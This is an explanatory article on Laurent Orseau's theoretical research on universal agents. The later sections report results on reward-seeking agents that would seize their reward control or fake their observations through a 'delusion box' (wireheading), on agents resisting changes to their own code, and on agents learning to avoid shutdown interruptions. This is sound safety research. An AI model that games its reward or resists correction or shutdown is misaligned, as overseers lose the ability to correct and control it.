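# Laurent Orseau: career and main research, from Rennes and AgroParisTech to Google DeepMind

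## Education in Rennes and first research at AgroParisTech, 2003 to 2010

Laurent Orseau is a French computer scientist who works on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents and on search algorithms with proven limits on their running time. Much of his theory concerns reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. He taught at AgroParisTech in Paris and later joined the AI company DeepMind. AI safety researchers read him mainly for his proofs about idealised agents with unlimited computing power. If such an agent fails at its task, the fault lies in its goal or design, so faster hardware would not fix it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, cite his work when they call one of these agents a useful model of powerful, goal-driven AI.

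Orseau earned two master's degrees in Rennes in 2003, according to the biographical note in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One was a professional degree in computer science from the National Institute of Applied Sciences (INSA), an engineering school, and the other was a research degree in artificial intelligence from the University of Rennes 1. In 2007 he completed his doctorate and became maître de conférences at AgroParisTech, a school of life sciences, food and the environment. MIRI translates the title as "associate professor"; it is a permanent teaching and research post one rank below full professor.

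### Learning by imitation

The record of the thesis, Orseau (2007), *Imitation algorithmique*, lists both INSA Rennes and the University of Rennes 1. The full title translates as "Algorithmic imitation: online incremental learning of sequences", where "online" means the learner updates as each data item arrives.

His short papers from the same years explain the problem. In *Think Aloud Imitation Learning* (2006), Orseau presents imitation as a compromise between learning entirely alone, which may take an extremely long time, and having a programmer write each behaviour by hand, which leaves the agent no autonomy. A teacher's example supplies the intermediate steps, but only the visible ones. Orseau's test case was counting. When a teacher counts objects silently, the imitator can't observe the running total and has to discover it unaided, which is as hard as learning to count without a teacher.

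Orseau based his solution on the think-aloud protocol, a research method in which people say their thoughts aloud while solving a task. Recurrent neural networks, the usual tool for learning sequences, carry information forward through internal loops that an observer cannot see. Orseau replaced those loops with a single external one, in which the agent hears what it says. Such an agent can keep a running total only by saying it aloud, so a second agent can copy the whole procedure. With experience, the agent can predict what it would hear and skip the speaking, which turns the loop into a kind of inner speech.

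In *Learning to Count by Think Aloud Imitation*, a paper for the 2007 IJCAI conference, Orseau tested the idea on a benchmark counting task, using a network that combined neural units with basic first-order logic. He reported that the network learned very fast and generalised accurately, although it had no initial bias toward counting. One counting task is weak evidence for a general method, and no later title in the csauthors.net bibliography *Laurent Orseau* mentions imitation. The next entry is from 2010 and is about a very different kind of agent.

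### Agents, environments and AIXI

That paper, *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, appeared at the Algorithmic Learning Theory conference. It is about universal agents, which are idealised agents designed to act in any computable environment.

At each time step $t$, the agent sends an action $a_t$ to its environment, which returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The interaction history $h_{<t}$ is everything that happened before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks its next action from the history. An environment $\nu$ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after a given history and action. It may change over time, and it may never let the agent start again.

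Agents of this kind usually discount the future, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the value of a policy from a given history is

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\left[\,r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots \mid h_{<t}\right].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected amount, and the factor $(1-\gamma)$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The highest value any policy can reach is $V_\nu^*$.

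When the agent knows its environment, finding the best policy is a matter of calculation, however long. As Hutter (2002) points out, that theory breaks down when the environment is unknown. Marcus Hutter's answer, which he introduced in 2000, was an agent called AIXI that plans over all computable environments at once. It borrows its starting assumptions from Ray Solomonoff, who had proposed in the 1960s to weight hypotheses by the length of the programs that produce them. An environment $\nu$ gets the weight $w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Ten extra bits cut the weight by a factor of about a thousand. The weighted sum of all the environments is a single mixture environment, $\xi$:

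$$\xi(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}).$$

Here $e_t$ is the pair of observation and reward at step $t$, and the double bar means "given these actions". As the history grows, environments that predicted it badly lose weight to those that predicted it well. Kim and Lee define AIXI as the best policy in this mixture. For an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps and no discounting, the choice at step $t$ is

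$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{t:m}\mid h_{<t},a_{t:m}).$$

Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each "max" picks the best action for the situation that results. So AIXI takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it, because no program can compute the weights exactly.

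AIXI is defined so that no agent collects more reward on average over all computable environments under these weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) therefore treats AIXI as the upper bound on one formal measure of intelligence, the Legg-Hutter score. AIXI also needs no separate rule for when to explore, because its best plan already includes any experiment likely to gain more reward later than it gives up now.

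### Why AIXI can stop exploring too early

AIXI is optimal on average across environments, but this does not guarantee that it learns to act well in the particular environment it is in. In a 2010 paper, Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that it does, at least on average over time.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, set out the two standards at issue. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, its shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero:

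$$V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that shortfall over all steps so far goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps on which it makes them goes to zero. Both standards are also lenient because they compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. An agent in an inescapable trap therefore counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there.

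AIXI and every other Bayesian agent with a static prior fail even the weak standard. A static prior is one whose initial weights are fixed in advance and change only as evidence comes in. Lattimore and Hutter found this failure somewhat surprising, because researchers normally assumed that Bayesian agents decide when to explore in a principled way. The difficulty arises because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and can stay wrong indefinitely about the others. By contrast, Solomonoff's original theory was about prediction, where the next symbol arrives whatever the predictor guessed.

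Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) work through a small example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. The agent has two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either gives 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the case where action 1 gives 0 forever and spreads the other half over the possible switching steps, with weight $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ on step $i$. Its discount factor is 0.9.

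At step 0, it is worth trying action 1. With probability 1/4, action 1 already gives a reward of 1, which the agent can then collect forever. Otherwise the agent loses one step and returns to action 0, which has a value of $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. The expected value of trying is therefore $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875$, compared with 0.5 for never trying.

Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. Every switching step up to 100 is ruled out, and the probability of "never" climbs to 102/103. Even if any later switch meant perfect reward at once, another attempt would be worth at most

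$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103}\times 1 \approx 0.455,$$

which is less than 0.5. The agent therefore sticks to action 0. Action 0 pays 1/2 under every hypothesis, so the steps that follow carry no information, the probabilities stay where they are, and the same calculation gives the same answer forever. If action 1 in fact begins to pay at step 500, the agent will go on collecting 1/2 when it could have 1. The shortfall is 1/2 at every step from then on, and its average tends to 1/2 as well.

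For AIXI, which has infinitely many hypotheses, the proof is by contradiction. It uses a deterministic environment $\mu$ in which a safe action gives a reward of 1/2 and a risky one starts a run of zero rewards, long enough that discounting makes later rewards almost negligible. If AIXI took the risky action infinitely often, the true value would be close to 0 each time, and because AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, its estimate of that value would also have to fall toward 0. But the history never contradicts $\mu$, so $\mu$ keeps at least its original weight $w(\mu)$, and the safe action guarantees 1/2 there. The estimate therefore can't fall below $w(\mu)/2$, so AIXI must eventually stop taking the risky action permanently. A second environment can match $\mu$ up to that point and afterwards give a lasting reward of 1 for the risky action, which AIXI will never discover.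 Orseau called this the "good enough" effect.

The argument holds for any initial weights, as long as every computable environment gets some weight. A prior that favours the right environment helps there, but another environment can still be built to defeat that prior.

### Repairs and their price

The natural repair is to make the agent explore more than its own calculation recommends. Lattimore and Hutter's agent has a fixed list of environments and usually follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history. At step $n$ it also has a probability of $1/n$ of starting a burst of random actions about $\log n$ steps long. The bursts have to lengthen because some rewards appear only after many correct moves in a row, which isolated random actions would almost never produce. They also become rare enough that the share of time the agent spends on them approaches zero. Lattimore and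 Hutter proved that, with the discounting described above, this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment. They expected that adding such bursts would also repair AIXI, but did not prove it.

They also showed that no deterministic policy can meet the strong standard under any computable discounting, and that no computable deterministic policy can meet even the weak standard. Weak optimality is also impossible if an agent's planning horizon grows in proportion to its age. Such an agent would have to explore for stretches as long as its life so far, and the losses from that exploration would not average out to zero.

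Choosing at random avoids part of this problem. Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and colleagues (2016) used Thompson sampling, an old method in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if it were the real one, and then draws again. The true environment never loses all its weight, so the agent keeps returning to the policy that suits that environment, and its expected shortfall goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues describe a later agent, Inq, that meets the strong standard under the usual discounting. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to gain more information. Kim and Lee's agent has no model of its environment. It predicts its own future reward and takes a random action at a small fixed rate, and its eventual shortfall can be made as small as one likes. Their proof assumes that the agent's set of possible predictors includes the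 correct one, which is a demanding condition because the correct predictor depends on how the agent itself behaves.

However, exploring enough to guarantee optimality is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in environments that offer no way to obtain near-perfect reward forever, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 cause any given event, including its own destruction, unless it at some point becomes unable to cause that event. The agent must succeed in every environment, so it cannot stop trying anything for good, because in some computable environment one more attempt would bring perfect reward from then on. If each attempt carries even a small fixed chance of disaster, endless attempts make disaster certain. The agent avoids destroying itself only if it loses the ability to do so, which the paper counts as being incapacitated.

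This gives some support to Orseau's own reading of his result. The journal version, Orseau (2013), *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*, restates that AIXI can be suboptimal but adds that its behaviour is "still the most rational one". Given its weights, the agent in the two-action example is right to stop, since it would lose more by trying again than it could expect to gain. Cohen and colleagues likewise think it reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration is not worth the risk.

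## Universal agents with Mark Ring and Marcus Hutter, 2011 to 2014

Orseau's 2010 result relied on the standard assumption that the agent sits outside its world and that nothing in that world can tamper with its inputs, program or memory. Between 2011 and 2014 he removed these protections one by one, mostly with Mark Ring, a researcher at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA. In a summary for a seminar report, Auer, Hutter and Orseau (2013), *Dagstuhl Seminar 13321 Reinforcement Learning*, he gave the example of an intelligent robot that people train by sending it rewards and punishments from a remote control. He expected the robot to try by all means to get hold of the remote control and reward itself.

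### The delusion box

Researchers call this wireheading, which means gaining reward by controlling the reward signal or the inputs instead of doing the task. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, as LessWrong's *Delusion Box* notes. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) modeled the problem formally and asked whether agents with other goals would cheat too.

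Their model splits the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box" that stands between it and the agent. Each action $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t\rangle$ consists of a program $d_t$ that the agent writes for the box and an ordinary action $a^e_t$ for the inner environment. The inner environment returns an observation $o^e_t$, the box runs the program on it, and the agent sees only the result, $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists, but it can come to assign a probability $P$ to its existence by exploring.

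Ring and Orseau compared four agents that all plan as AIXI does but differ in their utility function $u(h)$, which assigns a value to each history $h$, and in how they weigh the future.

The reward-seeking agent values the reward it observes. With the box it can show itself a reward of 1 at every step, which is worth at least $P$ per step on average. Suppose that without the box it would earn an average of $\bar r$ in a world that contains one. Even if it would earn a perfect 1 in a world without one, honest work is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

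$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that can earn 0.5 honestly will switch by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, while one that can earn 0.9 may not switch until it is about 91% sure.

The goal-seeking agent gets a one-time utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Faking success takes as many steps as the shortest sequence of observations that would count as success. If that takes three steps and the real task takes ten, the agent will use the box when $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1/128. The prediction-seeking agent, which gets a utility of 1 for each observation it predicts correctly, also uses the box. As soon as it thinks a box is more likely than not to exist, it programs the box to produce a predictable sequence and stops observing the world.

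The knowledge-seeking agent has only one aim, to learn which environment it is in. Its utility is

$$u(h) = -\rho(h), \qquad \rho(h) = \sum_{q \text{ consistent with } h} \rho(q),$$

where $\rho(q)$ is the initial weight of environment $q$. Every observation that rules out some environments lowers $\rho(h)$ and so raises the utility. The box is no help with this. The agent wrote the box's program, so the output can't help it tell one box-containing environment from another. If it used the box constantly, $\rho(h)$ would never fall below the combined weight of all such environments. By studying the inner environment, it can bring $\rho(h)$ down toward the weight of the true environment alone.

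In his 2013 interview with MIRI, Orseau said more simply that an agent cannot feed itself new knowledge because it already knows what it would be feeding itself. He thought knowledge seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent cannot fake in this way.

Ring and Orseau offered these results as "statements" backed by "arguments", with proofs only where possible. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows how its environment works, and they expected the learning version to behave similarly. An agent that wants only knowledge has no reason to do anything people ask. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* favours computing utility from the agent's model of the world instead of its raw inputs, another remedy, taken from a 2012 paper by Bill Hibbard. If the model is accurate, the agent gains nothing by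 faking its inputs. An agent with a bad model might still make mistakes, such as taking a pistol for a hair dryer, but these would be simpler problems than wireheading.

### Telling knowledge from noise

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) developed the one agent that had not used the delusion box. He placed it halfway between Solomonoff's theory, which only predicts, and AIXI, which needs someone to supply rewards. A reward-seeking agent has to divide its time between using what it knows and looking for something better, while a knowledge-seeking agent only has to explore. Orseau proved that, for a class of functions that weight future steps, this agent is strongly asymptotically optimal when performance is measured by knowledge instead of reward.

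However, the agent works properly only in deterministic environments. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) explain in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that the mixture $\xi$ can give an observation $e$ a low probability for two reasons. The agent may be unsure which environment it is in, which is reflected in the weights $w_\nu$, or the environments may themselves be random, which is reflected in the values of $\nu(e)$. In a deterministic world each $\nu(e)$ is 0 or 1, so a surprise always eliminates some hypotheses, but in a random world the agent may learn nothing from a surprise. Orseau's 2011 agents, whose utility is $-\xi$ or $-\log\xi$ of the history, can't distinguish between these two causes. In the MIRI interview he said that such an agent might stare forever at a detuned television, and that one could fairly call this self-delusion.

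Suppose a screen shows one of 1,024 patterns at random each second, and the agent already knows this. Each look adds $-\log_2(1/1024) = 10$ bits to the agent's utility. Opening a drawer that is equally likely to hold a red or a blue ball adds 1 bit, and only once, so the agent keeps watching the screen.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired this by changing the utility to the information gained:

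$$u(h_{1:t}) = \mathrm{Ent}\big(w(\cdot\mid h_{<t})\big) - \mathrm{Ent}\big(w(\cdot\mid h_{1:t})\big), \qquad \mathrm{Ent}(w) = -\sum_\nu w_\nu \log_2 w_\nu.$$

The entropy $\mathrm{Ent}$ measures how uncertain the agent is about which environment it is in. Watching the screen does not change the weights, so the agent gains nothing from it, but it still gains 1 bit from the drawer. The new agent, KL-KSA, can handle all computable random environments. Orseau and his co-authors showed that it learns to predict the results even of actions it does not take, which AIXI may never learn. They also showed that it avoids inescapable traps. An agent whose only goal was to predict well might enter one, because a place where every action has the same result is perfectly predictable.

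Aslanides and colleagues tried simplified versions of these agents in a ten-by-ten maze with a dispenser that gave a reward at random 75% of the time. When only the dispenser's location was unknown, the 2011 agents found it and stayed, because it was the only source of randomness left. KL-KSA had nothing more to learn there, so it moved on and explored slightly more. When the walls were unknown too, KL-KSA explored far more than the others. In one run it ignored the dispenser and had discovered over 90% of the maze by step 440. The agents planned only six steps ahead, so the experiments illustrate the theory more than they test it.

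KL-KSA has been most useful as a part of other agents. Lattimore's BayesExp normally follows the same Bayesian policy as AIXI, but switches to KL-KSA's policy for a while whenever the expected information gain passes a threshold. Aslanides and colleagues list BayesExp as weakly asymptotically optimal, so targeted exploration fixes the problem Orseau found in 2010. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) uses a result from the 2013 paper to prove that its agent's exploration eventually fades away.

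### Mortal agents

A companion paper from 2011, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, considered agents that can rewrite their own program in an environment that can read it. Such an agent can change itself so that it no longer pursues its utility function, which Ring and Orseau treated as a form of death. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes the accompanying thought experiment, in which the agent is offered a reward larger than any it could otherwise obtain if it turns itself into a program that only ever takes some default action. A utility maximiser accepts, but if it has misjudged the offer, it ends up with very little and cannot recover. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges the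 future by its current utility function.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* also lets the environment overwrite the agent's program, which changes how the delusion box affects a reward-seeking agent. In Ring and Orseau's example, the only other program the agent could become is a "simpleton" that always sets the box's output to 0. The reward is 1 as long as the original program runs and 0 once the simpleton replaces it, so the best policy is the same as for an agent whose sole goal is to preserve its own code. The box alters only the reward part of the observation, so the agent can still watch the real world for threats.

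The other agents have a harder choice because they can cheat only by replacing what they see. The goal-seeking agent might first find safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then turn to the box. The prediction-seeking agent needs information to stay alive, but gathering it means making prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to survive to keep learning, but it gains nothing from survival alone. Ring and Orseau concluded that this agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's.

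Ring and Orseau based their equivalence between seeking reward and seeking survival on a case with two possible programs, and they extended it to real agents only "under reasonable circumstances". The equivalence still gives a reason to expect a reward-seeking agent to resist changes to its code, even though nobody gave it that goal. Their two 2011 papers won the Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize at that year's AGI conference.

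### Memories the agent can't trust

Orseau and Ring (2012) next removed the protection on the agent's memory. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, the environment can rewrite the agent's record of its past but cannot change its program. An agent with unlimited computing power can check the record by working out what it would have done at each point in the recorded history. If the recorded actions differ, the record is false.

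This check fails if the environment can predict the agent, because it can then write a false history in which the agent does exactly what it would have done. Reward-seeking agents are vulnerable because, as Orseau had found in 2010, they stop exploring in some environments and settle into computable behaviour. Orseau and Ring argued that an environment could fool such an agent infinitely many times, even if the agent had a reliable clock to count its steps. Encrypting the record would not help in general, since some environments give the agent no way to write to its own memory. A knowledge-seeking agent seems harder to fool, because an agent whose actions were always predictable would leave some environments untested. Orseau and Ring argued that a knowledge-seeking agent with a clock could be deceived only finitely many times, but they admitted they had not ruled out that an environment could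 build a convincing false history by systematically altering the real one.

They did prove that deterministic policies may no longer be optimal. In the proof, the environment resets the agent's memory to the same state after each step and gives no reward as long as the agent repeats its second action. A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same memory state, so it repeats that action forever and never gets a reward. If there are two actions, an agent that picks between them at random gets a reward of 1 about half the time. By contrast, an agent with a secure memory, such as AIXI, can always do as well with a deterministic policy as with a random one.

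An agent that knows its memory may be false also does not know how many steps have passed. Orseau and Ring proposed a way to estimate how likely each environment is to have produced the current memory, giving more weight to simple environments and early steps. They suspected that there is no single correct way to assign these probabilities.

### An agent computed by its world

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the separation between agent and world altogether. It builds on two earlier ideas. The first is the Legg-Hutter score, which AIXI maximises but which ignores the time and memory an agent needs. The second is Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality", which defines the optimal agent as the best program that a given computer can run, but still places that computer outside the environment.

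Orseau and Ring first moved the agent's program and memory into the environment, while an external device with unlimited computing power ran the program. Even in this setup, no reward-seeking agent can eventually do as well as any other in every environment, because for any agent there is an environment that checks the agent's code, always gives that agent a reward of 0 and gives every other agent a reward of 1.

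They then removed the external device, which leaves an embedded agent: one whose program and memory are part of the environment and computed by it. What remains is a block of memory somewhere in the world, and the question of which bits to write there at the start. Let $\pi_t$ be the contents of the block at step $t$. In this setting the contents take the place of a policy, since they determine how the agent behaves. The best starting contents are

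$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the best available estimate of how the world behaves, $u$ is the utility, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to step $t$. The set $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ contains every starting block of at most $\tilde l$ bits, the longest the programmers are prepared to write. After the first step, the agent can grow or shrink to any size the world allows.

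AIXI's formula has a "max" for every action, because AIXI chooses again at each step, whereas this formula has a single "max" at the beginning. After that, the environment determines what happens, so only whoever writes the first bits makes a real choice. The formula also has no separate limit on computing time, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets.

Orseau and Ring illustrated the idea with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules, such as Conway's Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells that includes a pattern called its heart. The utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives, but moving patterns from outside the square may destroy it. The best starting square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and if the square has enough cells, the agent may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them.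 The square doesn't need to contain a representation of the utility function. The agent may also drift away from its original cells, until no clear boundary separates it from the rest of the grid.

The equation defines the best bits but gives no method for finding them. Orseau and Ring acknowledged that people know far too little about $\rho$, which here stands for the universe. They also granted that for narrow AI, built for particular tasks, their framework could be a step backward from Russell's, because it makes an agent's individual actions harder to reason about. They received the Kurzweil Award for Best Idea at the 2012 AGI conference.

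### Objections and the 2013 interview

Orseau answered two objections to the framework in the interview with MIRI. One was that it is too general. If any block of bits can count as an agent, the theory seems to lose the defining features of an agent, which are taking in observations and acting on them. Orseau replied that the traditional framework is just as permissive, since it allows a "stone" that ignores its inputs and always outputs the same value. He added that real AI systems may copy themselves or spread across many machines, and asked how anyone could then pick out a single agent. Two of his 2014 papers are about such cases, with agents that can be copied or teleported.

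The other objection was that the framework is too hard to use. Orseau accepted the difficulty but said "don't blame the framework, blame the real world". He had aimed for a more realistic account, even if it made theorems harder to prove. His argument supports the definition as a description, but it does not make designing an agent with it easier. Orseau thought it probably had little relevance to applied machine learning. He also said the traditional framework is quite safe to use as long as nothing can damage or alter the agent's "brain". An agent in that framework can still foresee that a falling anvil would destroy its body. But he expected future AI systems to face a huge number of attempts to tamper with their code.

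He considered approximating AIXI a very plausible route to general AI. Such a system would find simple models of its environment and plan with them, but he preferred an agent that learns how to model its environment, which he regarded as deeper. He found it hard to judge whether hand-designed cognitive architectures would keep working on their own for decades. He favored simple, general designs with a proof that they converge or have some other important property, because a proof can give confidence that a design will work "for more than a few days ahead". He also named several fields that might lead to thinking machines if their researchers wanted to build them, including deep recurrent neural networks, which he introduced with "let's get bold".

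Orseau had two objections to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. He thought Schmidhuber had not formalised it fully enough to show whether and how it works, and that searching for proofs would take too much computation. He compared the machine with Levin search, which tries out programs until one produces a desired output. Levin search is already barely practical, even though its programs are quick to run. The Gödel machine must also search for a proof for each candidate, which he estimated very roughly would raise the computation required from exponential to double-exponential. He thought that proofs based on simulating a limited number of future steps might work better, but that the result would look much like an approximation of AIXI.

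Self-improvement by proof also has a logical problem. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* avoids the question of how an agent should reason about itself by scoring every possible starting program from outside and picking the best, whether or not that program can reason about itself. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, used a similar model to study agents that must reason about themselves, and that approve a change to themselves only if they can find a proof in its favour. If an agent's reasoning about its successors is too powerful, that reasoning becomes inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad changes, but if it is too weak, the agent can't approve even obviously good ones.

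By late 2025, theorists building on AIXI were approaching embedded agents through prediction instead of proof. They started from a world with several learning agents. To predict the others, an agent has to allow for what they believe about it, so it needs a model that includes itself as part of the environment. The proposed agents therefore predict their own actions as well as their observations, and remain uncertain about themselves as well as the rest of the world.

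## The move to DeepMind and research on AI safety, 2014 to 2020

Orseau moved from AgroParisTech to DeepMind, by then part of Google, between August 2014 and January 2015. In August 2014 he helped run the AGI conference in Quebec City and co-edited its proceedings, Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider (2014), *Artificial General Intelligence*. The slides for his talk there, Orseau (2014), *The Multi-Slot Framework*, still give an AgroParisTech address. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice dated 11 January from an existential-risk research centre, lists him among the Google staff who had signed a letter calling for work on making AI beneficial as well as capable. The list of signatories in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives his employer as Google DeepMind, and MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible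 agents* (2016) describes him as a research scientist there.

### Why interruptions bias learning

In 2013 Orseau expected an intelligent robot to try to seize the remote control that delivers its rewards. His best-known safety paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), studies what an agent learns when people repeatedly use a button to stop it. The paper assumes that the reward function is correct. Orseau wrote it with Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and was also a research associate at MIRI.

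Their opening example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry in boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, the operator shuts it down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Trying to fetch a box therefore earns an average reward of 0.5, which is less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The operator only wanted to keep it dry, but the robot learns from the shutdowns as if they were part of the task, so it would have a reason to disable the shutdown button if it could.

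Leaving the interrupted episodes out of the training data doesn't solve the problem, because doing so introduces another bias. Armstrong had earlier proposed giving the agent a reward that cancels the effect of a single interruption. The 2016 paper deals with repeated interruptions, without changing the agent's rewards or observations.

### Interruption as a forced change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. The agent has an ordinary policy $\pi$, called the base policy, and an interruption policy $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$, which might make it stop moving or step back from a cliff. Together these form the interruptible policy:

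$$\mathrm{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a_t\mid h_{<t}) = \theta_t I(h_{<t})\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a_t\mid h_{<t}) + \big(1-\theta_t I(h_{<t})\big)\,\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t}).$$

The function $I$ takes values between 0 and 1 and indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption. For example, it could be 1 when the operator has pressed the button and 0 otherwise. The probability that the agent then obeys is $\theta_t$. If $\theta_t$ is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy nine times out of ten after a press, and its own policy otherwise. $\theta_t$ is part of the agent's design and does not depend on how often people press the button.

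If the operator always stops a robot at the same doorway and the robot always obeys, it can never learn what lies beyond and so may never find the best policy. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let $\theta_t$ start below 1, so that the robot sometimes disobeys, and required $\theta_t$ to approach 1 over time.

A base policy is safely interruptible if, for any $I$ and any interruption policy, some such sequence of $\theta_t$ lets it become asymptotically optimal by the standard of a world without interruptions. This optimality is judged in the situations that the interrupted agent actually reaches. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to several agents learning together, describes it more simply as learning a policy that would gather rewards optimally if there were no more interruptions. Like asymptotic optimality,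 safe interruptibility has a strong and a weak version.

An agent that maximizes its reward under interruptions can fail this test. Orseau and Armstrong proved this with an environment that has two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a discount factor of 0.5. In $s_1$, action $b$ gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent in $s_1$, while action $a$ gives 1 and moves it to $s_2$. In $s_2$, $a$ gives 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take $b$, which gives 0. Values here are plain discounted sums of rewards, so they can exceed 1.

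Without interruptions, always choosing $a$ is worth $1/(1-0.5) = 2$, and staying in $s_1$ with $b$ is worth $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$. The risky route is better. Now suppose that an interruption occurs in $s_2$ with probability 0.5. Even if nothing interrupted the agent after its first visit there, the risky route would be worth only

$$1 + 0.5\,(0.5\times 1 + 0.5\times 0) + \frac{0.5^2}{1-0.5} = 1.75.$$

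An agent that takes interruptions into account when it estimates future reward therefore always chooses $b$, so it never enters $s_2$ and is never interrupted. At every step it falls 0.2 short of what would be optimal without interruptions. Making the agent obey more reliably worsens the problem, because the upper limit on the value of the risky route falls from 1.75 to 1.5 as $\theta_t$ approaches 1.

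### On-policy and off-policy learning

Whether a learning algorithm behaves this way can depend on a single term in its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table $Q(s,a)$ of the estimated value of each action in each state. After every step, they move one entry of the table toward a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r_t+\gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}).$$

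Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, even if the agent takes a different one. It is an off-policy method, meaning it can learn the value of one policy while following another. Sarsa is an on-policy method. It uses the value of the action the agent actually takes, so it learns the value of the policy it is following, including the effects of interruptions.

In the two-state example, an interruption can force the agent to take $b$ after it moves to $s_2$. Q-learning still updates its estimate of the move with the value of $a$, the better action, and the estimate settles at $1 + 0.5\times 2 = 2$. Sarsa uses the value of the forced action about half the time, so its estimate can't settle above 1.75 and it learns to stay in $s_1$.

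Orseau and Armstrong fixed this problem with a small change, in a variant they called Safe-Sarsa. Its target uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if an interruption has forced a different one. The agent still obeys the interruption, but the forced action no longer enters its estimates.

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa require a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state despite the interruptions, so its obedience can't rise too fast. One schedule that meets these conditions is $\theta_t = 1 - c'/\log t$, where $c'$ is a constant of at most 1. With $c'=1$ and natural logarithms, obedience reaches 90% after about 22,000 steps but 99% only after about $10^{43}$. Another schedule counts visits to each state separately and reaches 99% in a state after 10,000 visits to it.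 A smaller constant makes the agent more obedient from the start but slows its exploration wherever people interrupt it.

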